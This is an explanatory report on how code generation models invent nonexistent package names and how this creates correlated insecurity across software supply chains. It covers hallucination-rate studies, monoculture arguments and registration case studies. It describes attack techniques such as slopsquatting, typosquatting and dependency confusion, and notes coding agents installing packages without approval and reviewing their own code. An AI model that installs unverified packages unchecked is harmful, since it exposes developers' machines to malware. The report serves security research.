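# Code generation models and correlated insecurity in software supply chains

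## Generated code in the software supply chain

A code generation model is a language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Developers use these models through chat windows, editors that complete code as they type, and increasingly coding agents, which write code, edit files, run commands and install software. Much of a modern program consists of outside packages, units of reusable code that a developer installs by name with one command. Public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, host these packages and let almost anyone publish them. A program's software supply chain is all the outside code, tools and services that go into it.

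A model can harm the software supply chain by writing a flaw into the code or by naming a nonexistent package, whose name an attacker may later register. Programmers made mistakes before these models existed, but millions of developers now use the same few models, so the same mistake can appear in unrelated projects.

### From prompt to running program

Suppose a developer asks a model for a web page where customers upload invoices and staff search them. The model returns perhaps two hundred lines of Python, including import statements for the packages the code needs, and a `pip install` command for them. A model that makes up a package often supplies function calls and parameters for it too, as Li and Gao (2025) point out in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, so the answer can look the same whether or not the package exists.

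When the developer runs the command, the installer looks up each name in the registry and downloads the newest version unless the command specifies another. It also downloads the packages that each of these needs, the packages those need in turn, and so on. A program that asks for ten packages can end up with hundreds, most of them chosen by people the developer has never heard of. A single compromised package is enough to deliver malware. Li and Gao cite ua-parser-js, an npm package with 7 million weekly downloads, which attackers hijacked for this purpose in 2021.

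Installing a package can run its author's code immediately. An npm package may include scripts that the installer runs before or after copying the files. A Python package that comes as source code may need to be built on the user's machine, and the build script is ordinary Python. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling components or checking the system, but they run with the permissions of whoever typed the command, so a malicious script can read that person's files, passwords and access keys. Some installers now block install scripts until the user approves them. That helps, but the package's code still runs when a program imports it.

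The next step is the build, which most organisations run on a continuous integration service. The service assembles and tests the program on a server whenever someone changes the code. A configuration file lists the steps to run and the plugins to fetch. On GitHub Actions, a widely used service, the file identifies each plugin by account, repository and version. A plugin's owner can delete a version label and attach it to different code, so the same label can later fetch a different program. Li and Gao sent 439,138 prompts to four models from the GPT and Llama families and found that the models invented plugins, web domains and GitHub accounts as well as packages. After the build, deployment puts the program on the servers that customers use.

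Developers who copied code from a chat window at least saw the answer and typed the install command themselves. A coding agent writes the import, runs the installer, and tries something else if it gets an error, often without asking for approval at each step. A person may first see the result in a pull request, the proposal to merge a change into the main code. By then, any install script has already run on the developer's machine. Rejecting the change keeps the package out of the product but does not undo the installation.

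Human review of generated code may not be thorough. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey that a vendor of code review software sponsored, covering 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said that they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 268 pull requests by agents, merged in July and August 2026, in public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. A human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The sample is small, and review practice differed by agent, with no second reviewer for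 most of the merged work of OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin.

### Three ways to exploit a package name

An invented package is one that a model names but that does not exist; research papers usually call this a package hallucination. It does little damage unless someone registers the name, because the install command fails. Slopsquatting is registering such a name so that people or agents who follow the model install the registrant's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025, from "slop", slang for poor AI output, and "typosquatting".

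In typosquatting, the older trick, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for people to mistype it. In dependency confusion, the attacker uses the exact name of a package that a company keeps in a private registry, and publishes a package under that name in a public registry with a higher version number. An installer that checks both registries may select the higher version and download the attacker's code. The security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique known in 2021 by using it to run harmless test code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

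A registry can look for typosquatting by comparing new names with popular ones, and a company can prevent dependency confusion by telling its installers which registry to use for which names. Neither measure catches every case of slopsquatting, because a name invented by a model need not resemble a popular package or match a private one. A model may also give the same wrong name to everyone who asks a similar question, whereas people's typing errors are spread over many misspellings. How often this happens varies a good deal between models.

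### Weakness classes and scanner findings

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a standard catalogue of flaws in the code itself. Each entry describes a type of flaw, or weakness class. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor can enter text that the database runs as a command. CWE-798 covers passwords and keys written directly into the code. A particular instance of a flaw in a particular product gets its own identifier in a separate list, the CVE.

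Researchers cannot attack thousands of programs by hand to count their weaknesses, so they mostly use static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known flaw patterns without running it. CodeQL and Semgrep are common tools. In the invoice example, a rule for SQL injection might check whether text from the search box can reach a database command without being cleaned first.

A static analysis match is a reason to inspect the code, but it does not prove that the code can be exploited. The input may be cleaned in another file that the tool did not connect. The value may come from a fixed menu that visitors cannot change, or the function may never run in the deployed product. To prove an exploit, someone has to run the program and show that an outsider's input does harm. Static analysis also misses some vulnerabilities. If a page fails to check whether a user may see an invoice, there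 may be no suspicious pattern to find.

If a scanner wrongly flags a harmless pattern that a model often generates, it will raise the same false alarm in every project that contains the pattern. The projects will then appear to share a flaw that none of them has.

### How much new code AI writes

Professional developers estimate that they now get about half of their new code from AI. The widest survey is *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. It asked more than 15,000 professional developers, between May and July 2026, about their previous month's work. On average, they said that agents had written about 47% of their code outright, that 38% was written with some AI assistance, and that 27% was fully manual. These figures add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.

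DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 52.7% for April to June 2026, across more than 500 organisations that use the company's software for measuring developer productivity. DX's newsletter *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) explains that the figure counts code that AI generated without major human rewrites, as reported by developers. The company warns that these reports can be too low, because people may overlook what autonomous agents produce, or too high, because they may exaggerate their AI use to impress an employer. DX's figures for the first quarter of 2026 also disagree, at 34% in the report and 27.4% in the newsletter, so the level is probably more trustworthy than the rate of growth. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a higher April figure of 75% for Google, which covers code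 that its engineers approved, and notes that the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured.

Public code shows less AI use, partly because only declared use is visible. Amplifying found an agent's mark on 30.1% of public pull requests in October 2026, across the 32 programming languages it tracks. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software most depends on. In July 2026, 5.32% of changes to these repositories had an explicit AI marker, up from 0.48% in August 2025. That share is a minimum for AI use, and a one-line change counts the same as a ten-thousand-line change. Still, it would be wrong to apply the figure of one half to these packages, because the evidence for it comes from developers' work for their employers.

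Developers rely on a small number of tools. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 39% of developers used Anthropic's Claude Code at work, 21% used GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. Copilot and Cursor can each run models from several companies, so two developers with different tools may get code from the same model, and two Copilot users may get code from different ones.

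### Correlated insecurity

Correlated insecurity is the tendency of separate projects to have the same flaw because of a shared cause, so that one attack works on many of them. It differs from the flaw rate, and either can be high while the other is low.

Take n projects, each with probability p of containing a certain flaw. The expected number of flawed projects is np, whether or not the projects influence one another. The spread around that number does depend on their connection. Each project on its own contributes a variance of p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of projects adds a covariance of r p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between any two projects. Added together:

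Variance of the number of flawed projects = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

If 1,000 applications each have a 10% chance of containing a flaw, the mean number of flawed applications is 100, whatever the correlation r between them. If the flaws are independent, r is zero and the standard deviation is about 9.5 (a variance of 90), so the count will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If r is 0.05, the variance is 50.95 times as large and the standard deviation rises to about 68. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice by comparing two projects, but it has a large effect on the spread of the total because there are almost half a million pairs.

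In one simple model that produces that correlation, each application has about a 22% chance of taking the relevant code from a single common source, and otherwise gets it independently. (Here r is the square of that chance.) Nine times in ten the common source is sound, and about 78 applications have the flaw. Otherwise, about 300 do. The average is still 100, but hardly any outcomes are close to it.

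With 100,000 independent applications, the standard deviation of the flawed share falls to about a tenth of a percentage point, but with r at 0.05 it stays near 6.7 points however many applications there are. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that every project has the same flaw rate. It does not require every pair to be equally correlated, since r can be the average over all pairs.

An attacker gains from this spread even though the mean does not change. Finding a flaw and writing a reliable exploit takes effort once, and reusing the exploit takes little. Suppose an exploit is worth developing only if it will open at least 200 applications. That practically never happens when flaws are independent, but it happens one time in ten in the common-source case. An attacker who can look through many kinds of flaw will choose the ones that reach that threshold.

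All this holds only if the shared flaw lets an attacker reuse an exploit. Two applications with SQL injection flaws in different pages and behind different logins will each need their own exploit, but the same attack works on any two applications that contain the same secret key or install the same invented package. A study that counts matching weakness classes can therefore find a strong correlation even where an attacker would save little work.

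### The monoculture argument

Long before code models, computer security had a version of this worry under the name of monoculture, a state in which many parties depend on the same component or the same source of decisions. The word comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a region that grows a single crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case, with Microsoft as its subject. Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. The paper argued that the Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Its central distinction is between redundancy and diversity. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but a thousand spares with the same vulnerability don't protect against an attack that can reach them all. The publisher was a trade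 association that had campaigned against Microsoft, although Geer and his colleagues worked independently of it. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer later credited the term to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who used it in 1997.

Some security researchers disputed the conclusion. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called the usual warning an oversimplification and argued for keeping a monoculture while adding automated diversity, in which software varies each copy to upset an attacker's assumptions. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, listed flaws in its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that running two systems costs more than running one, and that a single system locked down by experts is safer than two configured by less expert staff. He added that two systems provide little diversity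 compared with the millions of different genomes in a species. These objections also apply to code models, since a company that replaces one good model with three mediocre ones may get more flaws and very little variety.

The analogy with Windows is also loose because every Windows machine of a given version ran the same code, while a model's output changes with the prompt and from one attempt to the next. For generated code, r must be well below 1, but its actual value has to be measured.

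In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied the argument about shared components to shared decisions, and found harm even without an attack or another shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to its own ranking. A firm can use a private human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both used human evaluators.

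The proof starts from the point where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between using it too and staying with a human evaluator. Let U(H) be the expected value of the first hire when the firm choosing first uses a human. Let U(AH) and U(HH) be the expected value of the second hire, made by a human evaluator, when the first firm used the algorithm or a human respectively. At the point of indifference, the total value when both firms use the algorithm equals U(H) + U(AH). When both use humans, the total is U(H) + U(HH), which is larger because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly better than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but their total is still lower than if both used humans.

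The gap between private and collective results also exists in software, although the theorem does not apply there because two applications do not compete for the same function the way two firms compete for a candidate. Suppose a model halves the flaw rate in the 1,000 applications, from 10% to 5%, but raises r from zero to 0.05. Every team is right to adopt it, and the expected number of flawed applications drops from 100 to 50. But by the variance formula, the standard deviation rises from 9.5 to about 49. If the correlation comes from a common source, as before, there is now a one in twenty chance that about 260 applications have the same flaw. Independent programmers with the 10% flaw rate would practically never produce that many flawed applications.

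## How often models invent packages

The variance formula needs a flaw rate and a correlation, and two large studies partly supply both for invented packages. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which remains the baseline for later work, tested 16 models and found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, against 21.7% for open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. It also counted the names that all five models invent, which bears more directly on correlated insecurity.

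### The 2024 baseline

Three of the 16 models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and the other 13 were open models, including several sizes of Meta's CodeLlama and of DeepSeek Coder. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, the researchers had the model Llama 2 write coding tasks to match the descriptions of popular packages, one for each description. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript, and two in Python only. That makes 30 tests of 19,200 prompts each, or 576,000 code samples.

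Package names can't always be read directly from code, because an import statement names a module, and the package that contains the module can have a different name. For example, `import sklearn` requires the package scikit-learn. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected names in three ways. They took names from any install commands in the response. They gave the model its own code and asked which packages the code required. They also showed the model the original question again and asked which packages would be useful for it. They then looked up every name in complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024, and counted it as invented if it was missing.

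The models named 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of invented packages, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and the smallest CodeLlama had the highest, at 26.1% and 35.7%.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. An earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, four to six times the rates that Spracklen and colleagues found for the same models. Their method also has a weakness. Very few of the names came from install commands (1,381 of the 76,313 that GPT-4 Turbo gave in Python). Nearly all the rest were answers to the two follow-up questions, and the instructions for the question about useful packages required the reply to begin with a package name, so a model had to name one even when plain Python would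 do.

Python's standard library, the set of modules that comes with the language, is another source of error. If a model lists one of these modules as a required package, a check against PyPI may wrongly count it as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight open models had an average Python rate of 24.7% with standard-library modules counted as real, and 32.3% without that correction. Spracklen and colleagues describe no such correction, so their Python rates may be somewhat too high. But their lists of real packages would have included any invented name that someone had registered before January 2024, which would lower the measured rates.

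### Which inventions come back

An attacker who registers an invented name gains nothing unless a model produces the name again. To measure how often this happens, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. They tested only Python, using four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B). The same name came back in all ten reruns in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%, so most names recurred either every time or never. The name came back more than once in 58% of cases and exactly once in only about 3%.

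Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects each choice of word, may explain some of this stability. The main test used a temperature of 0.01 for its questions about packages, and at that setting a model gives almost the same answer every time. Most models run by default at 0.7 to 1. If the reruns kept the low setting, they would have overstated how often a developer sees the same invented package twice. Still, the procedure allowed some variation, since 39% of the invented packages never reappeared.

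The same study found much less repetition between models. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one model, even though the 16 models included several closely related ones that presumably shared much of their training data. Taken alone, this figure suggests that an attacker would have to target each model separately and that correlation between users of different models would be low. But it gives every name equal weight, whether one weak model produced it once or many models produce it every day. A better measure of the risk to developers is how many mentions of invented packages use a name that more than one model produced, which can be calculated from Churilov's data.

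### Five models in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov sent each prompt from the 2024 study once to DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected 199,840 responses. Churilov's software extracted package names from the install commands and import statements in each response, with no follow-up questions. The 2024 study obtained names differently, which affects any comparison between the two, although both express their results in the same unit. Churilov's published counts and rates imply about 144,000 package mentions, or about 0.7 per response, whereas Spracklen and colleagues collected almost four per code sample.

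The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1% and listed 127 "universal" names, which every model in the study invented. Those figures still circulate. For example, an October 2026 conference abstract from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) gives the old range. Version 4, from November 2026, replaces them all. The earlier versions checked names against package lists from 2025, so packages that appeared after the lists were made but before the test were counted as inventions. They also treated correct import statements as package names, which is the `sklearn` problem described earlier.

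For version 4, Churilov checked each candidate name against its live registry through two separate interfaces, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted the name as absent only if all four replies were "not found". If the package did exist, Churilov checked its creation date and still counted the name as invented if someone had registered it after the model's response. Churilov also removed names that the registries' rules forbid, and Python import names that a standard mapping links to a real package. The plan for these steps predates the first check, although the only proof of its date is Churilov's own repository.

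For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections cut the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were undecidable, and one was a spelling variant of a real name. The other models' rates also fell by about a fifth.

| Model | Invented, % of all mentions | % of Python mentions | % of JavaScript mentions | % of responses with an invented name | % of prompts with no usable code |
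|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

The rate per mention is the chance that a given package name is invented. The rate per response is closer to what a developer experiences, and it shows that between 21 and 34 of every 1,000 requests led to at least one invented package. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention but the best per response, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Without those empty responses, its rate per response is about 31 per 1,000, in the middle of the group. The differences per mention between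 GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues point out in *Package Hallucinations*, a 2025 article in the magazine *;login:*, that with tens of millions of code completions a day, even a rate of a fraction of a percent would produce tens of thousands of nonexistent packages.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Nearly all the apparent progress of the five 2026 models over the older commercial models is in JavaScript, where their rates of invented packages range from 1.7% to 2.9%, against 4.0% to 8.7% for the three OpenAI models of 2024. In Python the newer models are no better, at 4.4% to 6.0% against 3.6% to 5.8%. Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, because their overall rates all lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2%. However, 3.59%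 is GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone.

Models used to invent packages more often in JavaScript than in Python, but now they do so more often in Python. Across all the 2024 models, the average rate was 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript. In 2026, every model had a higher rate for Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. Churilov suggests that Python's naming conventions are harder to learn because package names mix several styles of punctuation and often differ from the names of the modules inside them.

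The reversal may be partly an artefact. Churilov's mapping for removing import names covers about 1,157 of the most common ones, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions. This inflates the Python figure but hardly affects JavaScript, where an import statement normally contains the package's own name. The results also reversed between prompt types, which Churilov does not discuss. In 29 of the 30 tests of 2024, Stack Overflow questions led to higher rates than tasks written by Llama 2. In 2026 the Llama 2 tasks led to higher rates for every model, with 4.8% to 5.4% of mentions against 2.3% to 3.1%. Many Stack Overflow questions need no outside package, but in 2024 the models had to name one anyway, which could explain the higher rates then.

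Comparisons within each study are safer because all its models went through the same procedure. In the 2024 study, the open models invented packages four times as often as the commercial ones. In the 2026 study, the only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it has 671 billion parameters, far more than the open models in the 2024 study. Small open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named.

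### Names that every model invents

After the corrections, 104 names remained that all five models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Exactly four models had invented another 128. Together these are about a tenth of the 2,282 distinct invented names. The rest were each invented by three or fewer models, but mentions of the names are distributed very differently.

| | Distinct names | Invented mentions | Mentions per name |
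|---|---|---|---|
| Universal names | 104 (5%) | 2,699 (42%) | 26.0 |
| All other invented names | 2,178 (95%) | 3,664 (58%) | 1.7 |
| Total | 2,282 | 6,363 | 2.8 |

The total of 6,363 is the sum of the five models' invented mentions. On average, a universal name occurs 26 times, about 15 times as often as other invented names. Some difference is inevitable, since a name must occur at least five times to be universal, but 26 is well above that minimum and amounts to about five mentions per model. Each model saw each prompt only once, so these names mostly turned up in answers to different questions. This is stronger repetition than in the 2024 reruns, where the question stayed the same.

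Because of this concentration, the 81% figure offers little reassurance. Although most invented names come from only one model, a name that a developer encounters has roughly a 42% chance of being one that all five models produce. This estimate holds only if developers' questions resemble the test prompts, which over-represent popular packages and popular questions. An attacker who registered a name that all five models invent could reach customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at once. Switching among the five models would not protect a development team from these names.

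Outsiders can register only some of the names. PyPI prohibits certain names and treats some spellings as identical, and its security team told Churilov that these rules left 41 names from the earlier list available. The security company Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names on that list to be registrable, for a total of 53. Nobody has published an updated total for the corrected list or the number of mentions that the registrable names account for, so 42% is an upper limit on what an attacker could capture through universal names.

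Four of the npm names may not be errors. They begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that belongs to the makers of the Ember web framework, and refer to modules inside Ember's main package. Code that imports them can be correct, although installing them separately would fail. These four names account for 148 of the 2,699 mentions, too few to change the overall result.

Churilov also compared the models in pairs using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names both models invented divided by the number that at least one of them invented. The average is 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlap the most, with 344 shared names out of 1,005, or 0.34. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company but are near the bottom at 0.18, so a customer cannot judge the overlap between two models from their brands. Like the 81% figure, the Jaccard similarity gives every name equal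 weight and so understates the overlap in what developers see.

### An accidental publication

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of universal names to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day, Churilov accidentally put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. Most other invented names had never been public, so Churilov used the mistake as a natural experiment to test whether publishing invented names makes people more likely to register them.

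The data do not show that people registered published package names more often than unpublished ones. Over about six months, someone registered 1 of the 104 universal names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. Models invent universal names more often than the others, so the main test compared them with names that exactly four models had invented, matched for frequency and length. People registered none of the 87 universal names, which had been published, and 2 of the 101 four-model names, which had not. The difference is −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

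The experiment was too small to show that publishing such names is harmless. Churilov calculates that it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more, and the interval includes a tripling of the rate. The list also seems to have reached few people. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and Churilov knows of one public copy of the repository.

The low overall registration rate is more informative about attackers' behaviour. Anyone querying these models for slopsquatting targets would find the universal names early, because they are so common. Yet only one of the 104 was registered in six months, and that package was empty. Even if only half of the names were open to registration, this doesn't look like a systematic effort to claim them.

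Among the other 24 registrations, one npm package contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files of the remaining 22, and their owners may be attackers, researchers or developers who liked the name.

The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed as malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. npm now holds each of its 13 names with a placeholder, so a developer who installs one gets nothing harmful. Models can keep recommending a malicious package after a registry deletes it, so the registry has to block the name for as long as they do.

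### Why models invent names

A language model writes code piece by piece, choosing each piece according to what tends to follow similar text. After `pip install`, the next piece has to look like a package name. If the right package is common in the training data, its name is by far the most likely continuation. For a rarer task, the model may not have seen a suitable name often enough to reproduce it, but it has still learned how package names are usually formed. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, a security vendor's study of 100 coding tasks, describes models joining familiar word parts into plausible names. Most answers in that study contained no invented package, but an answer could contain two to four when the prompt asked for several novel libraries together.

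*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation. If a model cannot distinguish false statements from true ones using its training data, some errors follow from the statistics of learning alone. Further training might correct them, but most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know," so guessing raises a model's score. Package names fit this explanation well because the form of a name doesn't show whether anyone has registered it.

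Several results from the 2024 study are consistent with this. All 16 models invented more packages when asked about topics or packages from the previous year, which the training data covers less well. Randomness causes only a small part of the problem at ordinary settings. For the OpenAI models, the rate of invented packages rose slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1 and sharply above that, but restricting the models to their most likely words did not reduce it, since an invented name is often the most likely output.

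Spracklen and colleagues also found that deleted packages, which a model might remember from its training data, explain only 0.17% of the invented Python names. Only 13.4% are within two characters of a real package's name, so few are misspellings. Confusion between languages explains more than deleted packages do, since 8.7% of the invented Python names are real JavaScript packages.

Missing knowledge does not fully explain why models invent packages. When the researchers asked whether a package was valid, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek recognised their own inventions with over 75% accuracy, while CodeLlama called most names valid. At least some models therefore contain information about a name that they do not use when writing code, and some methods for lowering the rate of invented packages take advantage of this.

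### Why different models invent the same names

Churilov proposes two reasons why different models invent the same package names. First, companies train their models on much of the same public text, and tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, so any model that learns from those pages can pick up the same wrong name. Second, models extend naming conventions beyond the cases where they apply. The Ember modules look exactly like separate npm packages, so several models can produce the same false install command without having read it anywhere. Both explanations are plausible, but Churilov did not trace any name to its source and cannot tell which matters more. Both imply that if a company retrains only its own model, the wrong name will persist elsewhere.

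A different kind of experiment supports the idea that the request matters more than the model. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests, including requests to use packages that do not exist. The models answered 54% of them with baseless code. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model. At least 16 of the 17 models failed on 33 of the requests. The failures were therefore strongly correlated across models, even though the models came from many developers and ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

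The user supplied the false name in these requests, so the experiment shows how models respond to a wrong name from a tutorial, a colleague or another model, not how often they invent one. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names, but they wrote code 94% of the time for fictional names with ordinary spelling. On nonexistent packages and software features, models of up to 7 billion parameters failed 88% of the time, and those of at least 80 billion failed 61% of the time. But DeepSeek V3.2, the largest, wrote code for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. A team that uses one model to write code and another to review it should not expect the reviewer to notice an invented package from its name alone.

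### Newer models and web search

No published study appears to have measured how often Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 invent packages. The closest substitutes are the five models Churilov tested, which were not their makers' strongest even in April 2026. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and three families of open models on 2,794 tasks in Rust, a language for systems software. Rates of invented packages were similar across companies, model sizes and settings, whereas Spracklen and colleagues found a wide spread in Python and JavaScript. A Rust project downloads a package only if a separate file declares it, so an invented name in the code itself usually causes a failed build. The danger arises when a developer or agent tries to fix the build by adding the name to that file.

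Another reason for caution about the 2026 rates is that Churilov reused prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had released in January 2025. Newer models may have trained on those prompts, which would make the measured rates too low, and Churilov did not add new prompts for comparison. DeepSeek's results are also uncertain because the company's service reported a different model identifier during the same period and may have switched models during or shortly after the test.

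A coding agent with web access could invent packages much less often than any of these figures, since it can look a package up before installing it. Churilov tested no such agents. TrendAI found that agents with live search invented fewer packages than the same kind of model without it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found a far larger gap in a test of invented code repositories. The coding assistant Cursor fetched the right repository 93.4% of the time when it searched first, but tried to fetch a nonexistent one 99.1% of the time when it did not.

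## Packages registered under invented names

Two security researchers registered invented names before any attacker did, put nothing harmful in the packages, and counted the downloads. Their experiments are still the best evidence that people and agents act on invented names. Security companies have since described several malicious campaigns as slopsquatting, but they have much weaker evidence that a model supplied the names.

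### An empty package called huggingface-cli

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`. Developers get it by installing a differently named package, `huggingface_hub`, with the command-line option. Code generation models often gave the shorter command `pip install huggingface-cli`, although PyPI had no package of that name.

Bar Lanyado found the invented package name `huggingface-cli` while asking GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Cohere's Coral 47,803 how-to questions about programming. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024, Lanyado reported that an empty package under that name was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from automated scanners, and concluded that the 30,000 were authentic, but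 the post does not give the nonsense package's download count. All four models invented 215 of the same names, an early sign of the overlap that Churilov measured two years later.

This control accounts for machines that fetch every new package, but not for people who guess the name. Anyone who knows that the tool is called `huggingface-cli` might well type `pip install huggingface-cli`. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says they could have come from generated code, mistaken advice on message boards or user error.

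Lanyado then searched GitHub and found that repositories belonging to several large companies used or recommended the package. One was GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, whose installation instructions included the wrong command. A Register article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, counted Alibaba among the businesses "fooled by AI", but nobody has shown where the project's maintainers got the command. They have since corrected it. Until then, anyone who followed the instructions would have installed whatever the owner of the package name had uploaded, even if they had never used a model.

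### How react-codeshift reached 237 repositories

The command `npx` runs a program from an npm package and offers to download the package if the computer doesn't have it. In July 2025 Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, began searching npm for `npx` commands that referred to packages nobody had published. Eriksen extended the search to GitHub that December and found `react-codeshift` in more than 200 repositories. The name combines the names of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026, when 237 repositories contained it.

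Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces all 237 to one commit (a saved set of changes) from 17 October 2025, which added 47 model-generated agent skills to a public collection. Agent skills are instruction files that a coding agent loads for particular kinds of task. At least two of the skills, one for modernising React code and one for upgrading dependencies, included `npx react-codeshift` commands with convincing paths to files inside the nonexistent package.

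About 100 of the repositories were forks (copies of a whole repository that GitHub makes on request) and still had the file in its original place. One user copied it into more than 30 repositories. Other people moved it to different folders or translated it into Japanese, and one replaced `npx` with `bunx`, which fetches packages from the same registry.

A model had to make this mistake only once, because the error then spread through copies of a text file. Its spread did not depend on how often models repeat a name, which Spracklen and colleagues and Churilov measured, and retraining the model would not have removed the copies. However, the 237 repositories represent far fewer than 237 independent projects. A fork takes one click and its owner may never use it, and Eriksen found no major repository among the copies.

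The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files, because downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero. This is a reasonable inference, but a person who pasted in the command would produce the same download record. If the package had been malicious, it would have reached at most 12 machines in those five days, plus any real users among the first day's 74.

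### What a download count measures

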